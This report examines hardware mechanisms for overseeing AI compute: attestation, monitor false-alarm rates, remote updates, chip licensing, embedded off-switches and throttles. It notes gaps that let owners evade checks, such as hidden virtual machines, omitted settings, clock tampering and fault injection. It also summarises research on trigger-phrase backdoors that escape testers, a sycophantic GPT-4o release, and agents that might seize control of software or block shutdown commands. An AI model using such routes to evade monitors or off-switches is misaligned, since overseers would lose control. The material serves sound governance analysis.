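Gloria Z wrote this assessment during a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. It broadly favours private auditing but identifies a "gaping hole". An attestation report covers only one virtual machine, so the owner could start a second one on the same computer with a different model and no checking program. The first would not detect the second because the hardware isolates them from each other.

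Even a small amount of hidden computing could matter. If the owner of 10,000 GPUs concealed 1 per cent of their capacity, and each GPU performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in just under four months.

The attestation report may also omit something important, such as a setting that turns off the filters. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised omissions of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. Model hashes can have a similar flaw. If the software takes the hash before it has finished preparing the model, two models that behave differently could have the same hash.

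All attestation depends on trust in the chip makers, and this trust may be the hardest problem to solve. Anyone who controls a maker's certificate keys can produce valid reports for any software without having a chip, so rival governments would probably not accept reports that depend on a single maker.

Gloria Z thinks that most of the security flaws are fixable and that several cruder checks could together help account for the missing computing. Inspectors could compare declared work with power and network readings or rerun a random sample of jobs. They could also give a GPU a calculation it could finish in time only if the declared model was already in its memory. Nobody has yet shown that these checks can account for all the computing in a large data centre.

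A verdict is also hard to challenge when the conversation behind it is kept private. If the checking program wrongly flags a toxicology student as a poisoner, the regulator sees only an alert, and someone has to read the conversation to discover the error.

### Why most alerts would be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs a month and 10 of them break the rules. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted jobs would produce about 9 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones each month.

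true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 112 is genuine, and the monitor misses one violation entirely.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a higher false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, which would mean about 3,060 false alerts. Its accuracy of 98.2 per cent is a poor guide to the number of false alerts here, because training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs in the study, while violations make up only one job in 10,000 in this example. The company could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alerts, but it would then miss more violations.

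If each alert took two hours to investigate, the company would need about 12 full-time investigators. A second automatic check of the flagged jobs would reduce the work if it used different evidence, such as records of network traffic. If this check was as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, it would leave about eight real violations and 10 false alerts. In practice it would probably do worse, because an unusual but permitted job may look suspicious on both checks.

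Investigators could then ask the remaining customers to explain their jobs and rerun some of the work in a trusted execution environment. If doubts remained, a regulator with legal authority could open the records or visit the site. Leaving the most intrusive steps until last would spare most innocent customers from them. Automatic penalties would be hard to justify, since stopping every flagged job would interrupt about 111 permitted jobs for each violation caught.

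### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act relies on companies to keep records, whatever hardware they use. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner if someone has died.

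None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

Hardware could make the logs harder to falsify. Suppose a job applicant claims that a hiring system rejected them unfairly in March. The employer could edit the log or claim it had used a different version of the model. If the system ran in a trusted execution environment, the machine could sign each entry along with a hash of the model and a hash of the previous entry. An investigator would then notice if anyone had changed an entry or removed one from the middle. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar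 use for self-driving cars, whose operators could prove in court that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit.

A signed log still contains only what the system's designers chose to record. It could prove which model scored the applicant and what score it gave, but a person would have to judge whether the score was unfair. Many of the high-risk systems covered by the Act's logging duty, such as a bank's small credit-scoring model, also run on ordinary processors, which most proposals for AI chips leave out. Hardware would add more if a company ignored the Act and kept no logs, because a register of chips combined with power readings could at least show that the company was running something large.

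## Changing a deployed system remotely

When monitoring or a complaint shows that a deployed system is misbehaving, someone may want to correct it without collecting the hardware. A developer that hosts its own model can replace it. To correct copies on other people's machines, the developer has to send a remote update, which is a change to the system's parameters, rules or firmware sent over a network.

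### What an update can change

Suppose a company has sold a million home assistants, each running a model with 8 billion parameters. The company learns that the model sometimes recommends too much paracetamol for small children. It could respond by changing any of five parts of the system.

| Part | Possible response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All the parameters | Send a retrained model | Large download, and any of the model's other abilities may change |
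| A small add-on to the parameters | Train extra parameters on correct doses and send only those | Answers on other subjects may change too |
| A filter or its threshold | Block replies that look like advice on doses | Also blocks some correct advice |
| A rule set | Make the assistant look up doses in an approved table | Works only if the software recognises a question about doses |
| Firmware | Prevent the device from running the model without the new filter | A mistake may stop the device from starting |

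A filter is a separate program that scores each reply and blocks any above a threshold, so the company can make it stricter by lowering the threshold. Filters and rules don't correct the model's own errors, but engineers can read a rule before they send it and predict most of its effects, which they cannot do with millions of new parameters.

A rule can also serve as a stopgap. In April 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found that its cars might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. Records from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, show that Waymo responded by changing its cars' maps and tightening the weather limits on where they could operate, and that all 3,791 affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April, the day Waymo introduced the limits. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix in May.

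The size of an update matters when it has to reach many devices. If the home assistant stores each parameter in 4 bits, the whole model takes up 4 gigabytes (GB):

8 billion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4 GB

Sending a full 4-gigabyte (GB) model to a million devices means transferring 4 million GB. The company's servers would have to average 46 GB a second to finish in a day. An add-on made with a method such as LoRA might take up 40 megabytes, so a million copies would total 40,000 GB, a hundredth as much. On a slow connection of 10 megabits a second, a customer would wait about 53 minutes for the full model and 32 seconds for the add-on.

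The add-on works properly only with the exact parameters the engineers trained it on. If some customers have an older version of the model, the company needs a separate add-on for them or has to send them the full model.

### One update from start to finish

If the company chooses the add-on, its engineers train it, compress it into the format the devices use, and package it with a version number and a hash of the model it belongs to. They then test the finished package on real devices, because compression can change a model's answers. The tests should cover questions about doses and everything else customers use the assistant for.

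An authorised employee signs the package with the company's secret key. The signature covers the add-on, the version number and the list of compatible devices, so nobody can relabel an old package as a new one. The company can then send the package over any network, because the signature will reveal any tampering.

The device calculates the package's hash and checks the signature with a public key that the company installed at the factory. It also checks that the package is for this type of device and this version of the model. If everything matches, the device stores the new add-on and restarts. A device with room to keep the old add-on too can return to it if the new one fails to start.

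Devices can use a counter that only goes up, stored in protected memory, to block a return to an old, flawed version. After the device installs version 7 and raises the counter to 7, it refuses version 6. But this also prevents the company from legitimately undoing a bad update. The company can deal with this by waiting to raise the counter until version 7 has run without trouble for a few days, or by signing the old software again as version 8.

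A careful company releases the update in stages. If the new software crashes one device in 2,000 and the company sends it to 1,000 devices first, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one will crash. If the company then sends it to another 10,000, the chance of at least one crash in that group is over 99 per cent. A company that stopped there would have crashed five or six devices instead of 500. Stages work best for faults that are easy to detect. A crash shows up in telemetry within minutes, but a parent who receives a plausible but wrong dose may never report it.

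Finally, each device sends an attestation that it has loaded the new version, including a hash of the add-on. If 940,000 of 1,000,000 devices confirm, the company doesn't know whether the other 60,000 are broken, unused, offline or owned by people who refused the update.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Engineers have to test a changed model to find out whether it is safer than the old one and whether it still does its old job, because a valid signature shows neither. Recent research gives them reason to test widely.

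In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. They also trained a version to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That version gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed the model. The experiment shows that a narrow change can affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. It does not show how often ordinary updates go wrong, because a developer would not deliberately train a product on flawed code.

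Engineers can also edit a model directly, altering selected parameters to correct a single fact. This takes less computation than retraining. However, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) found that it works much less well than earlier papers had claimed. Under more realistic tests, success fell from about 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row, which matters for a product that might need small corrections for years.

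OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI hosts the model, so it could restore the old version for everyone. A company whose model ran on a million devices in customers' homes would have had to send a second update, and some devices would not have received it.

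### Waymo's software recalls

Remote updates can work well when one company makes the software, owns the vehicles and operates them, as Waymo does. US law treats a software correction for a safety defect as a recall, even when no vehicle goes back to a workshop.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Similar incidents had happened in Phoenix in April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began updating the software on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driving without a human had the new version. Waymo filed the recall report on 2 July. The recall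 covered 3,871 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, so it did not have to notify any other owners.

Waymo updated every affected car in 13 days, which few manufacturers could do, but the update did not solve the problem. In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company could show it had fixed the fault. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Later that month it issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and roads where people were directing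 traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

An earlier Waymo recall had a similar outcome. Some of the company's cars had driven past school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo tested a correction and released it in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. That count alone does not prove the update was useless, because the period after it was longer and the number of journeys may have changed. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and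 has received no citations since March 2026.

A regulator that ordered a change to an AI system would therefore need evidence of how the system behaved afterwards, as well as attestation that every machine had the new software.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

On 19 July 2024 a remote update caused one of the largest computer failures on record. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty file for Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes the device count to Microsoft, which also said that the affected machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices.

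The file contained data describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for, rather than a new version of the program, so it resembled the filters and rule sets in an AI system more than a change of firmware. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the format for these files, which had 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never read the missing value. The new file specified something to look for there, so Falcon read past the end of its list of values and crashed the computer.

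CrowdStrike had checked the file, but the checking program also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. The company had further reason for confidence because the format had passed a stress test in March and four earlier sets of instructions had worked in production. However, neither the test nor those instructions had required Falcon to read the 21st value.

The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release the data files in stages, and it promised customers more control over them only after the failure. Treating the data files differently was a mistake, because a program with deep access to the operating system can crash on bad data as easily as on bad code. A first release to even a few hundred computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

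CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) notes that computers offline throughout that period were not affected. Recovering the affected computers took much longer, because a computer that crashes every time it starts may never stay on long enough to download a correction, and staff had to repair many by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), just over 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online on 24 July, and about 99 per cent on 29 July. The company has since added a test of every new set of instructions, staged releases, a way to reverse updates, and settings that let customers decide when and where updates arrive.

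A mandatory update to AI chips could fail in the same way. If every chip had to install the same file by the same deadline, operators could not hold some chips back as a precaution.

### Updatable rules on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a proposed design, called FlexHEG, for AI chips with built-in rules that can be updated. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work for others to check. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any operation that would take a training run over a set limit, or by letting a powerful model run only with certain safeguards.

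The hardware is still a proposal in the literature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules "conceptual". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the FlexHEG study, sketches a $10 million to $100 million research programme to develop a working version. The programme would put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the data centre, because outside engineers could modify that card more easily than the chips.

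The rules would change through signed updates. The guarantee processor would hold a list of authorised parties and install an update only if enough of them had signed it. For example, seven governments might agree that any four could lower a limit on training within a fixed range, but that replacing the whole system would take six. An update could also change the list of signatories or the number of signatures required. This makes the scheme adaptable, but it also means that six of the governments could exclude the seventh.

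David Dalrymple, who originated the idea and co-wrote the study, wanted chips that would protect their owners from later abuse. The chips would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so nobody could add a requirement to send information to a government.

The study concludes that this last part is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. The chip would need a permanent bottom layer of firmware that could recognise a forbidden update. Engineers would therefore have to define in advance, in a formal language, what counts as a back door or as reporting to an authority. A harmful rule may not look like either. For example, an update could require every chip to fetch a random number from a server in Geneva before starting a job. The rule would not mention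 reporting, but the server's operator would learn when each chip was working and roughly where it was. The language would have to be broad enough to express useful new rules and simple enough for engineers to prove that no rule could leak such information. The bottom layer would also have to be right the first time, because nobody could correct it later. Even if engineers managed all this, the parties with power over the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

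Petrie and his co-authors therefore suggest a more modest version, which they think best keeps the spirit of the original idea. The chips would only verify claims about their use, with "no mechanism for forced updates". An owner could still commit to a rule for a fixed period and be unable to remove it until the period ended. Other parties could check this commitment before making their own. The researchers keep enforced rules as an option for governments that want them, but an owner who chose that version would have to trust the signatories not to misuse later updates.

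The modest version also provides less of the benefit. If researchers discovered a new danger, the signatories could publish a rule against it the same day, but only willing owners would adopt it.

### Offline devices and owners who refuse

A device that is switched off or disconnected cannot receive an update over a network, and its owner may have done nothing wrong. A robot may spend months in a mine with no signal, and some data centres are offline by design. Staff can bring these machines a signed update on a storage device, and the machines can check it in the usual way. A data centre could also use a data diode, a link that physically limits data to one direction, so that updates can enter but nothing can leave.

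Other owners choose not to update. A hospital that has spent months testing one version of a diagnostic model may not want a new one until it has repeated the tests. A company may suspect that an update will slow its chips or collect more data about its work. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards will also refuse an update that restores them. The developer cannot distinguish these cases by the version number, which is out of date in all three.

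Updates can be voluntary if the aim is only to let owners prove what their chips do. Attestation would show which version a chip had, and a business partner or regulator could decide whether to accept that version. Voluntary updates are not enough if every chip has to follow a new rule, because an owner who controls the connection can block the update.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes forcing updates through operating licences, each of which would state the oldest software version it allowed. An owner who blocked all messages would miss the next licence as well as the update, and the chip would stop working.

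An owner can delay an update until their current licence expires. With 90-day licences, an owner who renewed the day before an urgent update could ignore it for almost three months. Weekly licences would cut the delay to seven days, but for 10,000 chips the authority would have to issue 520,000 licences a year instead of about 40,000. The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. If it counts its own operating cycles instead of using a secure clock, an owner can leave it idle and save the remaining time for use under the old rules. The study suggests that usage reports could reveal this.

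Designers could limit the power of forced updates by giving each chip a basic mode that nobody can revoke. An owner who rejected the new rules could still run the chip at reduced performance. But the signatories could not repair a security flaw in the basic mode unless the owner cooperated, and owners who wanted to exploit the flaw would be unlikely to do so.

Owners might object less if security repairs and new rules came in separate updates. The hospital could then install a repair promptly and take longer over anything that changed its model's behaviour. FlexHEG also allows different numbers of signatures for different types of update, so the signatories could require more for new rules. Owners would still need to be able to check that a "security repair" did not contain a new rule, which is one reason the FlexHEG study recommends making the whole design open source.

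## Licences, throttles and off-switches in hardware

An authority can stop a distant chip by sending it a signed command or by declining to renew the temporary licence it needs to run. A command takes effect within seconds if it arrives, but the chip's owner can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. A temporary licence expires even if the chip is offline, so proposals for controlling chips held by unfriendly owners mostly rely on such licences.

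*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that no single switch can currently shut off AI. A company could turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many computers.

### How offline licensing works

Policy researchers call the expiring-permission scheme "offline licensing", because the chip can check its licence without contacting anyone. Suppose a regulator writes a short file stating that chip 4417 may run at full performance until 31 March. The regulator signs the file with its secret key and sends it to the owner, who loads it onto the machine. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, compares the number in the file with its own and confirms that the date has not passed. The check fails if the owner changes the date, which invalidates the signature,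 or copies the file to chip 4418, which has a different number.

On 1 April the chip either stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. A slowed chip would still let the owner test the machine and install the next licence, but the reduced speed has to be very low. At 1 per cent of normal speed, 10,000 chips would still have the computing power of 100 chips at full speed, which could be enough to run a large model.

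An expiry date works only if the owner cannot set back the chip's clock. A licence could instead grant a quota of operations, which the chip counts down. According to a RAND study that Ansari cites, the H100's existing counters could do this with added logic to enforce the licence's limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach, but also the weakest against a hostile owner. It would suit domestic rules for cooperative cloud companies.

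The regulator can attach conditions to each renewal, such as a location check, an attestation report or an inspector's visit, and withhold the licence if the owner does not meet them.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* estimates that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. This would require new firmware, which an exporter could install before shipping a chip, but a smuggler who already has a chip would have good reason to keep the old version. O'Gara and colleagues present offline licensing as a possible future use of hardware mechanisms.

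### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

Intel has already sold processors with features that customers could unlock by licence. TechSpot reports that the company unveiled the scheme in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Under the scheme, some fourth-generation Xeon server processors came with their accelerators (circuits that speed up particular tasks) and security features disabled. Customers could ask the server's supplier to enable them for a one-time payment or a subscription, according to TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*.

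Intel On Demand shows that a chip maker can sell hardware with locked functions and unlock them later for a particular customer. Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024) compared On Demand to the remote disabling of chips that AI policy researchers had proposed. But a Xeon without the extra licence was still a working processor, and its buyer knew what it could do. An AI chip under offline licensing would lose most or all of its performance when the licence lapsed, and the owner might not be able to get another licence at any price. Intel also had little need to defend against attackers with billion-dollar budgets, since a customer that valued the features that highly could pay for them.

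The scheme was still unpopular. TechInsights likened it to BMW charging drivers to use heated seats already in their cars. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and is reportedly ending the programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Its failure is evidence about what customers will accept voluntarily. A legal requirement covering all suppliers in a market would leave them fewer alternatives, although some might buy from suppliers the law didn't cover.

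Nathan Brookwood, an analyst at the research firm Insight 64, told Dark Reading that chip makers would not welcome security features that reduced AI performance, because they compete to build the fastest chips. His objection applies more to permanent limits than to licensing, which need not slow a chip with a valid licence. He also doubted that controls on law-abiding users would stop criminals.

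### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware licence may depend on a single check, and an attacker who defeats it unlocks the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent checks into the silicon. Each is part of a "security block", a small circuit that performs a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data across the chip. The block stops working when its permission runs out. If even a few parts of the chip stop working, its calculations come out wrong, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

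To get permission, each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs that number and returns the signature as a licence. The block checks the licence against a public key hardwired into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance. An old licence won't work because it matches an old random number. Every operation uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops when none are left. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

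This design avoids the weakness that the TEE.fail attack exploited, in which researchers extracted secret keys from processors. The main type of block stores no secret, so an attacker who examined every wire would find only a public key. Attackers would instead target the authority's signing keys. Anyone who stole them could license any number of chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

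Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Attackers can sometimes make a circuit skip a check by disturbing its voltage or firing a laser at it, but they would have to do this reliably in thousands of places. They could also try to rewire the chip with an ion beam, but the most common tools for this are too coarse for the tiny features of modern AI chips, and each cut risks breaking the circuit that the attacker wants to use.

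A flaw in the blocks' cryptography could still defeat them all at once, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authority share a secret of 10,000 bits. The block picks 50 of those bits at random for each licence, and the licence must supply them. An attacker who had recorded 100 licences would know at most half the secret and would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 bits. That leaves about 34 million combinations, which would take roughly a year to try at one per second.

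The design's main aim is to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a hostile state is a more ambitious goal. The design could achieve its main aim even if a skilled laboratory unlocked the few dozen chips it needed to run one copy of a large model.

Ansari compares this approach with the FlexHEG design, which puts one guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A single processor is easier to protect physically, but it is also a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks avoid that weakness, but they are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them.

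The embedded off-switch is still a design. Petrie reports no prototype and says integrating the off-switch would require substantial work from the leading chip designers. The extra circuits could complicate a chip's layout, and a fault in them could block lawful users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie* page lists building hardware off-switches among his current projects at the Future of Life Institute, but mentions no finished chip.

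### Slowing AI work without stopping the chip

Switching off a chip also stops any harmless work on it, so it is a drastic response to a suspicion that may be wrong, as most alerts about rare violations are. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes limits that an authority could tighten or loosen while a program is running. Ma and Forzani are particularly concerned about an AI agent that has gained control of the computer's software, so they place the limits in circuits that software cannot reach.

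A GPU computes an answer in two phases. In "prefill", it processes the whole question at once, doing a lot of arithmetic on data that it reuses. In "decode", it produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The limits restrict two types of fast memory inside the chip: the L2 cache, which all the cores share, and the "shared memory" within each core. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers cut each resource to an eighth of normal or, for delay, increased it eightfold.

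| Limit | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache returns data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

At an 80 per cent loss of speed, work takes five times as long. No single limit slows both phases that much, so an authority would need to combine at least two to slow a whole conversation severely. The effects of combined limits do not simply add up, because losing one resource may barely slow a program that is already waiting for another.

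These figures come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, since nobody has built the circuits into a real GPU. Ma and Forzani simulated the main calculations of three language models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They estimate that each limit would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a tiny amount for a GPU. After a cut, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

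The researchers also ran six other programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. The limits slowed these programs far less than the AI work, except that restricting shared memory also heavily affected a scientific simulation. Disabling some of the processing cores instead slowed nearly everything. The result is promising, but six programs are a small sample. A climate model or engineering program that relied on the same large matrix multiplications as AI would probably slow down too.

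Even a severe throttle leaves a fifth of the chip's speed. An owner with five times as many chips could do as much work as before, and a dangerous answer that normally takes a fifth of a second would arrive in one second. Throttling makes more sense against harms that depend on speed or volume, such as an agent attacking thousands of computers, where a delay gives people time to investigate. Ma and Forzani also argue that an AI could not regain much speed by rewriting its own code, because the programs they tested were already highly optimised, but they did not test an AI that was trying to do this.

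The study leaves open how to detect a dangerous system and who may trigger the throttle. A detector on the chip could trigger it, but this would require a much better understanding of what happens inside AI models. An outside authority could instead send a signed command, but an AI or a hostile owner could try to block it. A licence would solve the blocking problem if the chip slowed down whenever the licence lapsed, since blocking the authority's messages would then trigger the throttle.

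### How long a licence should last

A regulator that refuses to renew a 30-day licence could wait up to 30 days for the chip to stop. With one-day licences it would wait at most a day, but if its servers failed for a day, every chip it licensed would stop, including those in hospitals and banks.

A chip cannot distinguish a regulator that refuses to send a licence from one that cannot send it, so any reserve of licences that protects lawful users during an outage also lets a banned user keep operating. Owners can build up a reserve by renewing early.

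| Licence length | Owner renews every | Time a banned chip can keep running | Outage that could stop a lawful chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours |

A one-month licence is long enough for a large training run, since 10,000 H100s could pass the EU AI Act's compute threshold in about 12 days. In one day, they would get less than a tenth of the way there. Even a one-day licence may be too long for a model already in use, because an agent breaking into computer networks could do most of its damage before the licence expired.

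Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications after a failure. In an emergency, owners could exchange messages with the authority by satellite or carry them on a storage device. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, each of which receives two licences a day, so the authority would have to issue two billion signatures daily. Computers could produce them fairly easily, but the authority would have to run the service almost without interruption for years.

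A regulator could also combine long licences with an immediate stop command, which chips that stayed online would obey within seconds. This would help if criminals or a runaway agent had taken over an honest owner's machines, because the owner would want the command to get through. A dishonest owner could block the command and keep using the chips, but only until the licence expired.

Licence lengths could vary by owner. A hospital with a good record might get 90 days, while a new company in a country known for smuggling might get three days. The regulator would then have to decide whom to trust, and thieves would look for chips with months left on their licences. Under Petrie's design, thieves would have to keep the chips powered while stealing them, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts.

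### Isolated and critical installations

Critics object that chips that need regular permission to operate would be unusable in computers kept disconnected from outside networks, such as those a laboratory might use for classified data or a hospital for patients' records. They also object that whoever grants the permission could shut down essential services, a greater danger if that authority is a foreign government.

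Isolated sites can still receive licences. Staff can carry a licence in on a storage device, and a server inside can distribute it to the chips. A monthly delivery would be a modest burden for a laboratory that already brings in software updates this way, but a daily one would be expensive and would give intruders more chances to tamper with the device. Isolated sites therefore need longer licences, and the regulator has to accept that stopping their chips will take longer.

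Another problem with Petrie's main design is that information has to travel out as well as in. The blocks' random numbers amount to about 10 kilobytes, and a security officer cannot tell whether they are truly random or are secrets encrypted by a malicious chip. A simple licence with a chip number and an expiry date needs no outgoing message, but it needs a clock that the owner cannot alter.

One of Petrie's alternative blocks might avoid both difficulties. It combines a permanent identification number with a count of the licences it has used, so an authority that kept track of the count could work out the next number itself. Staff would only have to carry licences in. The authority could also sign a spare licence for emergencies, though the owner could use it even after the authority had withdrawn permission.

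Restarts are the harder problem for critical services. If a storm cut a hospital's power and network connection, its chips would restart on backup power with an allowance of zero, even if they had received a week's licence that morning. Longer licences would not help, so the hospital would need spare licences, a storm-resistant connection to the authority, or chips with a guaranteed basic level of performance. Critical services could also keep using ordinary chips under an exemption, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody was using the exempt machines for something else.

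### Replacing chips that have no switch

An off-switch built into silicon cannot be added to chips that owners already have. CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips, and suggested starting with tamper-evident devices where inspectors could make occasional visits. Later generations could have stronger protection. Ansari cites CNAS's timetable for secure counters, which is 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread. The same timetable applies to built-in enforcement.

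Rapid growth would make the older chips less important. Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If this continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would make up only about 4 per cent of the total after four years. But if the switch took three years to develop, the computing power of chips without it would first grow about twelvefold at the same pace. Their owners could go on using them for years, and people who wanted to avoid licensing might pay extra for them.

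Licensing only data-centre chips would also leave out much of the hardware that runs smaller models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that people can already run compressed versions of published models on consumer computers. Gomes favours hardware-based safeguards over restricting access to models, but lists older hardware among the problems such a policy has to address.

Firmware licences could fill part of the gap, starting with newly exported chips. The licences' weaker protection might be acceptable for a few years if inspectors visited the sites and the authority kept a register of chips. Owners could still avoid the licences by never installing the firmware, so the register would have to record which chips had it.

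### Representative Foster's plan for 2027

When Bill Foster described his plans for a US chip-tracking bill in May 2025, he also wanted the law to stop chips from starting without the proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* called this significantly harder than locating a chip. Foster said that lawmakers could work out the details with the companies that make the chips and the modules that contain them.

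The Chip Security Act leaves out that second step, so Foster plans to propose it separately in 2027. According to Infobae, each advanced processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

The published accounts leave out how long licences would last, who would issue them and whether the rule would cover chips already in use. How soon companies could comply would depend on the mechanism the bill required. If it allowed firmware licensing, companies might be able to comply within about a year on chips with suitable security features. If it required a hardened mechanism in the silicon and became law at the end of 2027, CNAS's estimates imply that such chips would not be widespread until some time between mid-2033 and the end of 2035.

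Congress would also have to decide whether a licence should depend on export permission or on how the owner uses the chip. Foster's 2025 proposal concerned export permission, so a chip in an approved country might qualify whatever its owner did with it. That kind of licence would be easier to administer, but it would not stop someone from misusing an AI model on a lawfully exported chip. A licence based on use would require the government to monitor what the chip is used for and give owners a way to challenge a refusal.

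## Which oversight tasks these mechanisms can serve

A regulator looking for smuggled chips needs different tools from a developer trying to stop its own agents, and in some cases someone can already do most of the task without special hardware. The table compares four tasks, based on original analysis rather than a published study.

| Task | Function needed | Who can already do it | What hardware would add |
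|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diverted chips | Identify and locate each chip | Exporters and the US Commerce Department, slowly | Frequent remote checks that a fake server would fail |
| Withdrawing a published model | Stop every copy | Nobody, though websites and cloud companies can remove some copies | Very little on existing machines |
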